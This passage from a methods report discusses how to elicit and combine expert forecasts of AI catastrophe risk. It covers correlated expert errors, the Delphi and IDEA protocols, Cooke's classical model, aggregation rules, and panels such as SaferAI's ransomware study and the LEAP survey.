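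That five-year range does not measure how uncertain the experts were. Around the same time, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Superintelligence is a higher bar, but his range still shows how uncertain a single forecaster can be. If fifty people as uncertain as he was all gave 2033 as their midpoint, their answers would show no spread, even though each person was very unsure.

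### Bensinger's survey of the community

Respondents to an earlier survey of the community disagreed widely. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and received 44 replies. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. One respondent answered 2%, and another 96%.

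The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean estimate of 80%, compared with 28% for those who named another employer. Colleagues at MIRI may have persuaded one another, or MIRI may attract people who already think catastrophe is likely. Five people are too few to say much about either explanation, but the gap is large enough that the number of MIRI staff on a panel could greatly affect its mean estimate.

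People in the community also misjudged their colleagues' views. Bensinger had claimed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance of a drastically worse future due to unsolved technical safety problems. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategic research, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10% to the closest question in his survey. A forum member who tried to predict the results made the opposite mistake, expecting a median of 6% on that question when it was 20%. Such mistakes matter if people adjust their own estimates towards what they think others believe.

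Social pressure can also push estimates down. One commenter on the results of the August 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers recalled feeling uneasy about answering honestly, for fear of making themselves or the community look weird. They had put 65% on outcomes that they expected respected colleagues to put at only 10%. They reported their real figures in the end, but had noticed that they gave lower odds of transformative AI arriving soon when talking to people who might find high odds off-putting. Bensinger suggested this happens because someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank.

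If this were the main effect, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than people give in public. The forum member who had tried to predict the results pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower averages than Bensinger's. One was the 2020 survey, which found a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for existential catastrophe from AI, even though it counted misuse as well as accidents. Bensinger's employer, MIRI, may be part of the explanation, since its staff made up 19% of his respondents who named an affiliation, against 2% in the 2020 survey. Bensinger also acknowledged that some people knew he thought the risk was high and might have wanted to agree with him.

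### Why disagreement does not rule out a shared error

People whose estimates range from 2% to 96% can still share a mistake, so a wide range doesn't prove that they are thinking independently. Suppose all 59 summit respondents multiplied several probabilities to reach their answers, as in Carlsmith's chain. They all learned from the same essay that one step has a 96% chance, when the right figure is 48%, and their answers vary only because they disagree about other steps. Every answer is then twice as high as it should be. Correcting the error would reduce the median from 25% to 12.5% and the range from 5–95% to 2.5–47.5%.

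Some disagreement also comes from wording. One person who answered 50% to Bensinger's question about AI systems' behaviour said that on a narrower reading their answer would be more like 15%. Two people who have read the same essay may still give very different answers if they understand the question differently.

### The effective number of experts

When experts' errors tend to go in the same direction, each additional expert adds less information. In 1985 the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how many independent experts such a panel is worth. Suppose *n* experts are equally good, and their errors have a variance of *σ*² and average out to zero in the long run. The errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*. (This is not the *ρ* in Meng's identity, which concerns who answers a survey.) The variance of the panel's average is

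$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The first term in the numerator comes from each expert's own error, and the second from the errors that pairs of experts share. Independent experts would have a variance of *σ*² divided by their number, so the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. For 59 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 59 divided by 18.4, or about 3.2.

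| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 59 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A panel's effective number of experts can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however many members it has. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 59 experts to 1,000 adds about a tenth of an effective expert. Adding one equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to the others' would add a full effective expert. To get that benefit, the modeller would have to give the newcomer extra weight, because one estimate in sixty hardly changes a simple average.

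Dependence also widens the margin of error. The summit respondents' answers had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the usual formula for 59 independent answers gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either side of the mean. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin is about 32 points. The margin grows partly because the effective number of independent answers is smaller, and partly because a shared error moves all the answers together, so the spread between them understates how wrong each one may be.

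This correction applies only if the modeller wants to estimate the risk itself. If the modeller just wants to know what summit attendees believe, the 59 responses still count as 59 answers, even if the respondents all read the same memos. The formula also assumes that a shared error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. If the community's sources consistently exaggerate the danger, the panel's average will be too high, and widening the margin of error won't correct it.

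### Why the correlation is hard to estimate

To measure the correlation between experts' errors directly, a modeller would need to know how wrong each expert was on many questions, and nobody can score forecasts of human extinction. The modeller also can't infer it from how closely the answers agree, because experts can agree by being right. Two doctors who both correctly diagnose measles agree completely without making any error. A shared mistake also leaves the spread of answers unchanged, so the 59 summit answers would have the same spread whether that mistake was zero or twenty points.

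Questions with known answers give some evidence of whether forecasters share errors. In the persuasion tournament, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. But a group whose members all expected too little progress in mathematics might be more divided, or wrong in the opposite direction, about whether a company could shut down a dangerous system. A correlation between errors on benchmark questions may therefore not apply to the later steps of a risk model.

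Assuming the same correlation between every pair of panellists is also a simplification. Two colleagues at MIRI probably share more errors than either shares with an academic in another country. A modeller could group panellists by employer, co-authors and main sources, and assume higher correlations within groups than between them. The values would still be guesses, so it makes sense to report the effective number of experts under several sets of values.

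### Experiments on social influence

Experts who talk to one another may share more errors, but they can also correct one another's mistakes. Two well-known experiments reached different conclusions about which effect is stronger.

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the group's average or everyone's individual estimates, while the rest learned nothing about other students' answers. Those who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate didn't become more accurate.

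Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017. More than a thousand people, in groups of 40, made estimates such as how many sweets were in a jar. In some groups, everyone was equally connected, and each person saw the average answer of a few others. These groups' average estimates improved, because people further from the truth tended to revise their answers more than people close to it. In other groups, everyone saw the answer of one central person. These groups' average estimates moved towards that person's, and improved only when that was also towards the truth.

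The summit had features of both arrangements. Ranking memos by attendees' votes gave many people a say, but recommending the work of a few prominent authors made those authors more central. A modeller who runs a discussion can at least wait to share a famous person's estimate until the others have given theirs.

The improvement Becker and his colleagues found may not carry over to questions about AI catastrophe. Someone who is good at judging how many sweets fit in a jar has some reason to be confident. On AI takeover, people may hold firm because they know more, or because they have built a career on their opinion. If the least accurate people are the most stubborn, discussion will make the average estimate worse.

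### Deference and its defenders

Nobody can check every argument in a subject that covers machine learning, biology, economics and international politics, so some deference is unavoidable. Some people in the community therefore distinguish an "independent impression", based on a person's own reading of the evidence, from an "all-things-considered" belief, which also accounts for what others think. A commenter on Bensinger's survey suggested asking for both, and predicted that the all-things-considered answers would be closer together.

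Deferring to others can make a panellist's estimate more accurate while making the panel as a whole less informative. Suppose ten panellists independently estimate a risk, and their estimates average 20%. Each then moves halfway towards the 50% estimate of a researcher they all admire. Their average rises to 35%, and the spread of their answers halves. To the modeller, the panel looks more worried and more united, although the only new information is one person's opinion. If the panellists had instead moved halfway towards their own average, it would have stayed at 20%, but the spread would still have halved.

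Close communities also have advantages. In *aog's shortform*, aog argues that "intellectual scenes", whose members develop ideas that seem strange to outsiders but make sense within a shared framework, are more likely to make original progress. The examples include the cluster around MIRI and Pause AI, united by high estimates of the probability of doom and a wish to pause or stop AI development, and the cluster around Constellation and Anthropic, which focuses on practical safety techniques.

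It is useful to ask a community with a shared framework how a disaster might happen, because its members' odd ideas can reveal routes to catastrophe that a panel of strangers would never think of. The modeller can then examine each idea on its merits. There is less reason to count every member's probability separately, because the shared framework also leads members to make the same errors.

Ngo has given a partial defence of deferring to the community's earliest members. He used to feel that they had been lucky to be so much more accurate than academics about AI progress. He now credits their skill, and believes that the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately people who were there early. But he has also objected to deference, complaining that a forum comment six people had marked as "helpful" offered only the reassurance of an authority figure.

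Even if Ngo is right about the early members, a panel of fifty people who defer to five of them provides little more information about the risk than those five would alone. A modeller can check for this deference by privately asking each panellist which people and texts most influenced their estimate, then counting how often the same ones come up.

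## Asking the questions and combining the answers

Asking panellists who influenced them reveals deference only after it has affected their answers. A modeller can prevent some deference by having each panellist write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. Most formal elicitation methods do this as part of a longer sequence: define the terms and test the wording, give everyone the same evidence, collect private estimates, share the reasons anonymously, let panellists revise their estimates, and combine the results.

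### Wording and evidence

A question should state the place, the period and the unit of measurement, so that different readings of it aren't mistaken for disagreement about the answer. Asking for a frequency usually helps too. "Out of 100 hospitals that intruders enter, in how many do they reach the main systems before anyone notices?" leaves less room for interpretation than "How likely are intruders to go unnoticed?" Pile sorting can show what panellists mean by a term, but the modeller should still test the finished questions on a few people outside the panel.

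Even then, some problems will get through. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of coral-eating starfish that surveyors would count in each two-minute sweep of a particular reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, which seems to have caused much of the variation in the first answers to them.

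Giving panellists the same evidence stops their estimates from depending on which reports they happen to have read or which attack was in the news that week. But a number in the briefing can become an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) therefore recommends withholding background data until after the first estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) instead gave experts as much context as possible from the start, including how often similar events had happened.

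The better choice depends on what the briefing would contain. A security engineer who has never seen figures for ransomware attempts could be wrong by a factor of a hundred unless the briefing supplies them. No such figures exist for AI takeover, so the numbers in a briefing would most likely be other people's forecasts. Experts would then defer to those forecasts, which private estimates are meant to prevent. A reasonable compromise is to hand out measurements at the start and keep forecasts for the discussion.

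### The Delphi method and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer questions in several rounds. Between rounds, a coordinator sends everyone a summary, typically the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons people gave, without their names. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or the planned number of rounds is complete.

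Anonymity makes it harder for panellists to defer to a famous colleague and lets them change their minds more easily without embarrassment. But they can still drift towards the median just because it is the median, as the Zurich students did when they saw one another's guesses. If a Delphi panel converges, the modeller should check whether the panellists who changed their answers gave a reason.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Panellists look into the questions and make private estimates, discuss the results with a facilitator, and then make a second and final private estimate. The coordinator then combines the numbers. Hemming and colleagues stress that the discussion is for sharing evidence, testing arguments and clearing up ambiguity, and panellists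 don't have to agree at the end.

For a quantity, such as how many attacks a criminal group attempts in a year, IDEA asks four things in this order:

1. the lowest value that is realistic
2. the highest value that is realistic
3. a best guess
4. how confident the panellist is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two answers

Panellists give their bounds before their best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Asking for "realistic" bounds discourages useless limits such as zero and a billion. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean that the panellist thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which panellists seldom believe.

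Since panellists choose their own confidence levels, the coordinator has to rescale the ranges to the same level before comparing them. Suppose one expert gives a best guess of 20 attacks and a range of 10 to 40, with 60% confidence. To turn this into an 80% range, the coordinator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, which gives about 7 to 47. If another expert gave the same best guess and range with 90% confidence, the range would shrink to about 11 to 38. Panellists see the rescaled ranges and can correct them in the second round.

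The fourth question makes less sense for a single event, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. An expert's probability for such an event is already a degree of belief, and few people can say how confident they are that it lies between 5% and 20%. For these events, experts using IDEA give only a lowest, highest and best probability.

In the reef study, 76 people answered the first round and 58 the second, working by email in eight randomly assigned groups. Most of the second-round participants (45 of 58) changed at least one answer. One had estimated 60 starfish per sweep, realised during the discussion that this was a mistake, and changed it to 0.6, which was much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Pooled group estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both. The questions were about things that scientists would measure within months, so the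 study is good evidence that the procedure catches slips and misreadings, but weaker evidence about questions where the panel's whole way of thinking might be wrong.

### How well status predicts accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) examines whether the most respected members of a panel should be given more weight. In 2010, Mark Burgman's team ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute, and then rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on factual questions from their field. They largely agreed on who would do best. The correlation between the ratings people gave themselves and those they received from others ranged from 0.68 to 0.94.

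These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. None of the six correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant, before or after discussion. The group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its most highly regarded member, and often much more accurate.

Status may still predict accuracy slightly. In four of the six workshops, people with higher status did somewhat better after discussion, and in the other two there was almost no relation. The six correlations average about 0.2 in the expected direction. With only 13 to 25 people in each workshop and five to ten questions, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. But at a correlation of 0.2, status would account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far too little to justify letting one eminent person outvote the rest.

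Other attributes may be more useful. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a study in which participants judged whether published findings would replicate, found no relation between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but scores on a numeracy test correlated moderately with accuracy. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

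### Cooke's classical model

A test might identify the best judges even if reputation can't. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in full in 1991, experts answer the real questions along with test questions, or "seed" questions, whose answers the modeller knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

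These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect the truth to fall below the lowest value once, between the lowest and middle values nine times, between the middle and highest values nine times, and above the highest value once. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the truth by giving enormous ones. The expert's weight is proportional to the product:

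$$\text{weight} \propto \text{calibration score} \times \text{information score}$$

Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

The scoring penalizes poor calibration heavily. Suppose Ana's counts in the four bins are 2, 8, 8 and 2, so the truth fell outside her 90% range four times instead of the expected two. Her calibration score is about 0.62. Ben is more overconfident, with counts of 4, 6, 5 and 5, and his score is about 0.0009. Even if Ben's information score is twice Ana's, he gets about 0.3% of the combined weight, so the combined answer is almost entirely Ana's.

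### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

The best-known evidence for Cooke's method is that it beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with this comparison. Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens judged the results by the same formula that set the weights, and on the same test questions. A method that favours the people who did best on a test will naturally look good on that test, but the modeller wants to know whether those people also do better on new questions.

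Evidence on whether performance weights improve group judgements is mixed. The reef study cites a later review of 73 studies as showing that they can. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which combined human and computer forecasts of US COVID-19 cases and deaths, the effect of performance weights depended on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. With one method, the weights improved the computer models' forecasts of deaths and worsened the human ones. With another, they did the reverse.

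*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that ten test questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. By their calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A short test can still identify someone as overconfident as Ben, but it can't reliably rank people who are all fairly good.

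Related test questions make this worse because Cooke's formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. When their answers share a cause, one surprise can push many of them into the same bin and make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimated that the 18 to 21 test questions in each of three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations, a statistical test designed to wrongly reject only 5% of calibrated experts rejected as many as 68%.

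Questions about AI benchmarks are especially prone to this, since the scores tend to rise together. Adding questions about company behaviour, incidents and regulation would help, if they are relevant to the risk.

For a panel on AI risk, the safer main result is the one that uses equal weights, with performance weights as a check. If the two give similar answers, the choice doesn't matter much. If they differ greatly, the modeller should find out which experts gained or lost weight, and on which questions.

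### SaferAI's ransomware panel

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published an exercise much like the hospital example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack. Human experts estimated AI's effects for only one of them, ransomware attacks by moderately skilled criminals on small and medium-sized companies. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the other eight.

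The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated ten parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at six stages of an attack, the ransom, and the victim's recovery costs. For each parameter, the team supplied a baseline value that assumed no useful AI, drawn from incident data and expert review, and the experts estimated the value at five levels of AI capability. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a range, a confidence level and reasons for each, then repeated the exercise after an online workshop led by superforecasters.

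Benchmark tasks defined the five levels. For a given task, the team asked how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given stage if it had full access to an AI system and that task was the hardest the system could solve more than nine times out of ten. Some tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, and others from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. Everyone therefore pictured roughly the same system, which they would not have done if the team had asked about "advanced AI".

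The anchor worked less well for stages that have little to do with hacking. Experts disagreed strongly about whether AI would make victims more likely to pay, because nobody could tell from a coding task how well a system negotiates. Some also doubted that a lack of technical skill was what kept new criminals out, since LockBit, a ransomware gang, had required partners to put down a deposit of one bitcoin. A modeller could turn that objection into a separate parameter, which is one reason to record the discussion as well as the numbers.

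Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities, and the variation in quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that this partly reflects real uncertainty about what very capable AI would mean for crime, but could also be an effect of the scale. A probability can't exceed 100%, so if attackers already succeed at a stage 60% of the time, two experts who expect improvement have to answer somewhere between 60% and 100%. The number of attackers has no similar limit, so if the starting number is 200, one expert could say 250 and another 2,000, and the closer agreement on probabilities therefore does not show that the experts knew more about them.

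Two experts' answers stood out. One gave a value only a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability. This expert may have carefully concluded that AI makes no difference to that parameter, or may have been tired, and the only way to find out is to ask. On a panel of nine with equal weights, each expert has 11% of the influence, so one slip can noticeably change the result.

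The team also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The results were mixed, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. This check measures humility more than accuracy, because an expert who knows something the others don't should be both far from the average and confident.

Another of the team's checks would be easy to copy. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe sending an expert reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified and supported with made-up reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is a small sample, but the test shows whether a person is reviewing the numbers or approving them without checking.

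In the experts' combined estimate of total losses, a minority of very high simulated values pulled the mean above the 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

### Five answers and three averages

When answers are very uneven, the method of combining them can matter as much as the answers. Suppose five panellists put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 80%. The mean is 23.6% and the median is 5%.

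A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The modeller converts each probability to odds by dividing it by the chance that the event does not happen, so that 80% becomes 4 and 5% becomes about 0.053. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.113$$

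which converts back to a probability of 0.113/1.113, or about 10.2%.

Changing one answer at a time shows what each average responds to.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 23.6% | 5% | 10.2% |
| 80% becomes 99% | 27.4% | 5% | 17.7% |
| 5% becomes 10% | 24.6% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 1% becomes 0.01% | 23.4% | 5% | 4.3% |

The mean suits a modeller who thinks one of the panellists is about right but has no idea which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the average of their answers, which is the number to use for expected losses. However, high answers dominate the mean. The panellist who said 80% contributes 16 of the 23.6 percentage points.

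The median is a good choice if some of the answers may be mistakes, such as the 60 starfish, or if the modeller wants to describe a typical panellist. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it. If the two highest answers fell from 30% and 80% to 6% and 7%, the median would still be 5%.

The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when panellists have different evidence and have thought carefully about small probabilities. It treats the gap between 1% and 0.01% as the serious disagreement it is. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles every panellist's odds, the combined odds double too, whereas the mean would rise only to about 30%, well short of double the odds. However, one careless answer near zero can drag the result down, and an answer of exactly zero makes the whole result zero. This is a real danger for AI risk, because people's extinction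 estimates can fall enormously when they answer as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

A modeller should choose the rule for combining answers before seeing them, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the rule that gives the result they want. For example, if a regulator will act on a risk above 10%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds would both trigger action, but the median would not.

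The report should include all five answers, whichever rule is used to combine them. Nobody on this panel believes that the risk is 23.6%. Three people think it is small and two think it is large, so the most useful next step is to find out why they disagree. The mean alone would not show this disagreement, because it would be the same if all five had answered 23.6%.

The calculation should also preserve the spread of the experts' answers. In a chain of two steps, for example, one expert might give each step a 90% chance and another might give each 10%. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the modeller averages each step first, both steps become 50% and the total is 25%. That figure combines one expert's view of the first step with the other's view of the second, a mixture neither expert holds. Murray and colleagues avoid this by using one randomly chosen expert's answers throughout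 each simulation.

### What procedure cannot correct

All three averages, and any weighted version of them, must fall between the panel's lowest and highest answers. If five panellists put a risk at 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, no choice of average or test-score weights will produce 3%, even if most of the people the modeller never invited would have said 3%. Discussion has a similar limit, because it can only draw on objections that someone in the room knows. A facilitator can read out an absent sceptic's argument, but nobody will defend it when the panellists attack it. Running the session well therefore doesn't correct for a one-sided panel.

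Performance weights could correct some of the imbalance if the panel includes a few dissenters who do well on the test. But test questions need answers that the modeller already has or will have soon, and experts who do well on those may not be good at forecasting rare catastrophes. If an expert gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none of them happens, that is only modest evidence that 1% was too high, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have the same record about one time in twenty. Few modellers could write 300 questions about rare disasters, and no panel will answer that many.

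The choice of test questions can also bias the result. Superforecasters would probably do best on questions about elections and AI experts on questions about benchmarks, so a modeller could lower or raise the panel's estimate of catastrophic risk by changing the test. It is therefore best to publish the test questions, and the reasons for choosing them, before anyone on the panel gives an estimate.

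## Widening the panel

A modeller who suspects that a panel is one-sided has to recruit different people, because averaging the panel's answers cannot add opinions that nobody on it holds. Every way of doing this has drawbacks. Paying participants uses up the budget, following up with people who did not reply takes weeks, and the newcomers may know less about AI than the existing panellists.

### Lists, payments and reminders

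Inviting everyone who has published at certain conferences is the simplest way to reach people outside the AI safety community, but most of those invited will not reply. Only 10% to 15% replied in Field's and Grace's surveys.

Payment gives people a reason to answer other than worry about AI. But the roughly $50 that Grace's team paid means more to a doctoral student than to the head of a research lab, so a flat fee may make a panel more junior as well as less alarmed.

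Reminders bring in more answers but do not show whether the people who stay silent hold different opinions. To find out, the modeller can pick a small random sample of them and try much harder to reach it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 invited experts reply, and their average estimate is 18%. The modeller picks 60 of the other 900 by lottery, telephones them and offers $300 for the answer to one question. Forty-five agree, and their average is 6%. If they are typical of the 900, the average for the whole list is

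$$0.1 \times 18\% + 0.9 \times 6\% = 7.2\%$$

The 15 who refused may be more worried. If their average were 20%, the figure for the whole list would rise to about 10%, still far below the panel's 18%. The calls cost $13,500 and took a few weeks. However, someone who answers one question by phone has probably thought about it less than a panellist who spent an hour on a survey.

### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found its members

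The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is an unusually ambitious attempt to include experts from more fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the persuasion tournament, launched it in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, in which 339 experts took part alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

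| Group | Members | Main sources of names | Pay per survey | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Most-cited authors; authors of top-rated conference papers | $167 | 44 minutes (all experts) |
| AI industry | 76 | Contributors to leading AI models; staff of well-funded AI companies | $167 | |
| Economists | 68 | Most-cited authors on AI and technology; a standing panel of US economists; conference attendees | $167 | |
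| AI policy | 119 | Research staff of institutions prominent in AI policy | $167 | |
| Superforecasters | 60 | A list kept by the company Good Judgment | $83 | 90 minutes |
| The public | 1,400 | People who had put unusual effort into the institute's earlier studies | $8 | 29 minutes |

The team also invited people whom *Time* magazine had named among the most influential in AI, and 12 of them joined. Invited experts could recommend colleagues, which added 172 names. A recommended person had to meet one of the other entry rules or have enough academic citations, normally more than 1,000. This requirement excluded only seven of those who enrolled, so the experts seem to have recommended well-qualified people, though they may have favored people who agreed with them.

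A full year of surveys from all 339 experts would cost nearly $680,000. Even at $167 for less than an hour's work, few people in industry took part. Of the 1,640 people on the team's full industry list, 57 (about 3%) completed a survey, compared with 96 of the 881 (11%) on the policy list. Superforecasters were much easier to recruit, and the team ended up with 60 of the 67 it invited.

Paying well and inviting widely did not remove self-selection. Murphy and colleagues compared the people who responded with everyone invited. Their definition of affiliation with effective altruism was deliberately broad and included people who worked on AI safety or catastrophic risks, or who had received money linked to the movement, either directly or through their employer. By this definition, 14% of the people invited were affiliated, but 28% of respondents were. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18%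 of the people invited but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism were therefore more than twice as likely to respond as other people, and lab employees were less than half as likely.

Reweighting the answers to correct for these imbalances barely changed the results. This is reassuring for the first three waves, which dealt mostly with AI's future capabilities and adoption, but less so for LEAP's later questions about catastrophe, on which effective altruists are more likely to differ from their colleagues.

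### What the groups predicted

LEAP's experts expected faster progress than the public did. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

The four kinds of expert gave very similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between fields, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed far more. When LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Knowing that an expert was an economist would not have helped a modeller guess which of these two groups they were in.

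This result is a problem for anyone hoping to widen the range of opinion by reserving seats for different professions. It may be partly because many of LEAP's economists study AI, and economists who pay no attention to it might answer differently. Reserving seats by field is still a good way to bring in knowledge of different subjects, but it is a poor substitute for recruiting people who disagree.

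The mix of professions also did not protect LEAP from shared mistakes. The median expert expected the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar underestimate on a benchmark of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

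### The 2026 waves

LEAP surveys the same people every month, so the team can track who changes their mind. In spring 2026 they repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

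On some questions, the superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did. They expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028. The experts said 2030 and the public 2037. A modeller who had added superforecasters in 2025 to supply low estimates of AI progress would no longer have been getting them on these questions a year later.

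The wave most useful to a risk modeller took place in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
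|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the persuasion tournament, the median AI expert gave a disaster of this size a 12% chance by 2100, without assuming any particular speed of progress. LEAP's median expert gave a lower chance even in the rapid-progress scenario. LEAP's wider panel is one possible explanation for the difference, since many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the tournament took place four years earlier and involved different people and months of argument.

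For smaller disasters, the order of the groups changed. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. People who doubt that AI will kill a tenth of humanity can still expect it to do serious damage, so the size of the harm affects both which group a modeller adds and whether that group raises or lowers the average.

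The same wave covered parameters closer to the hospital example. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which bears on whether anyone would stop a dangerous system in time.

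### A vote reported as a probability

In one of its first questions, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the paper presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out why the two figures differ. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to vote for it even if it does not. Her best forecast of the vote is

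$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

Another panellist might also answer 26% because he thinks rapid progress is far more likely but has little faith in his colleagues. The answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Some respondents probably also misread the question, as one superforecaster admitted he had.

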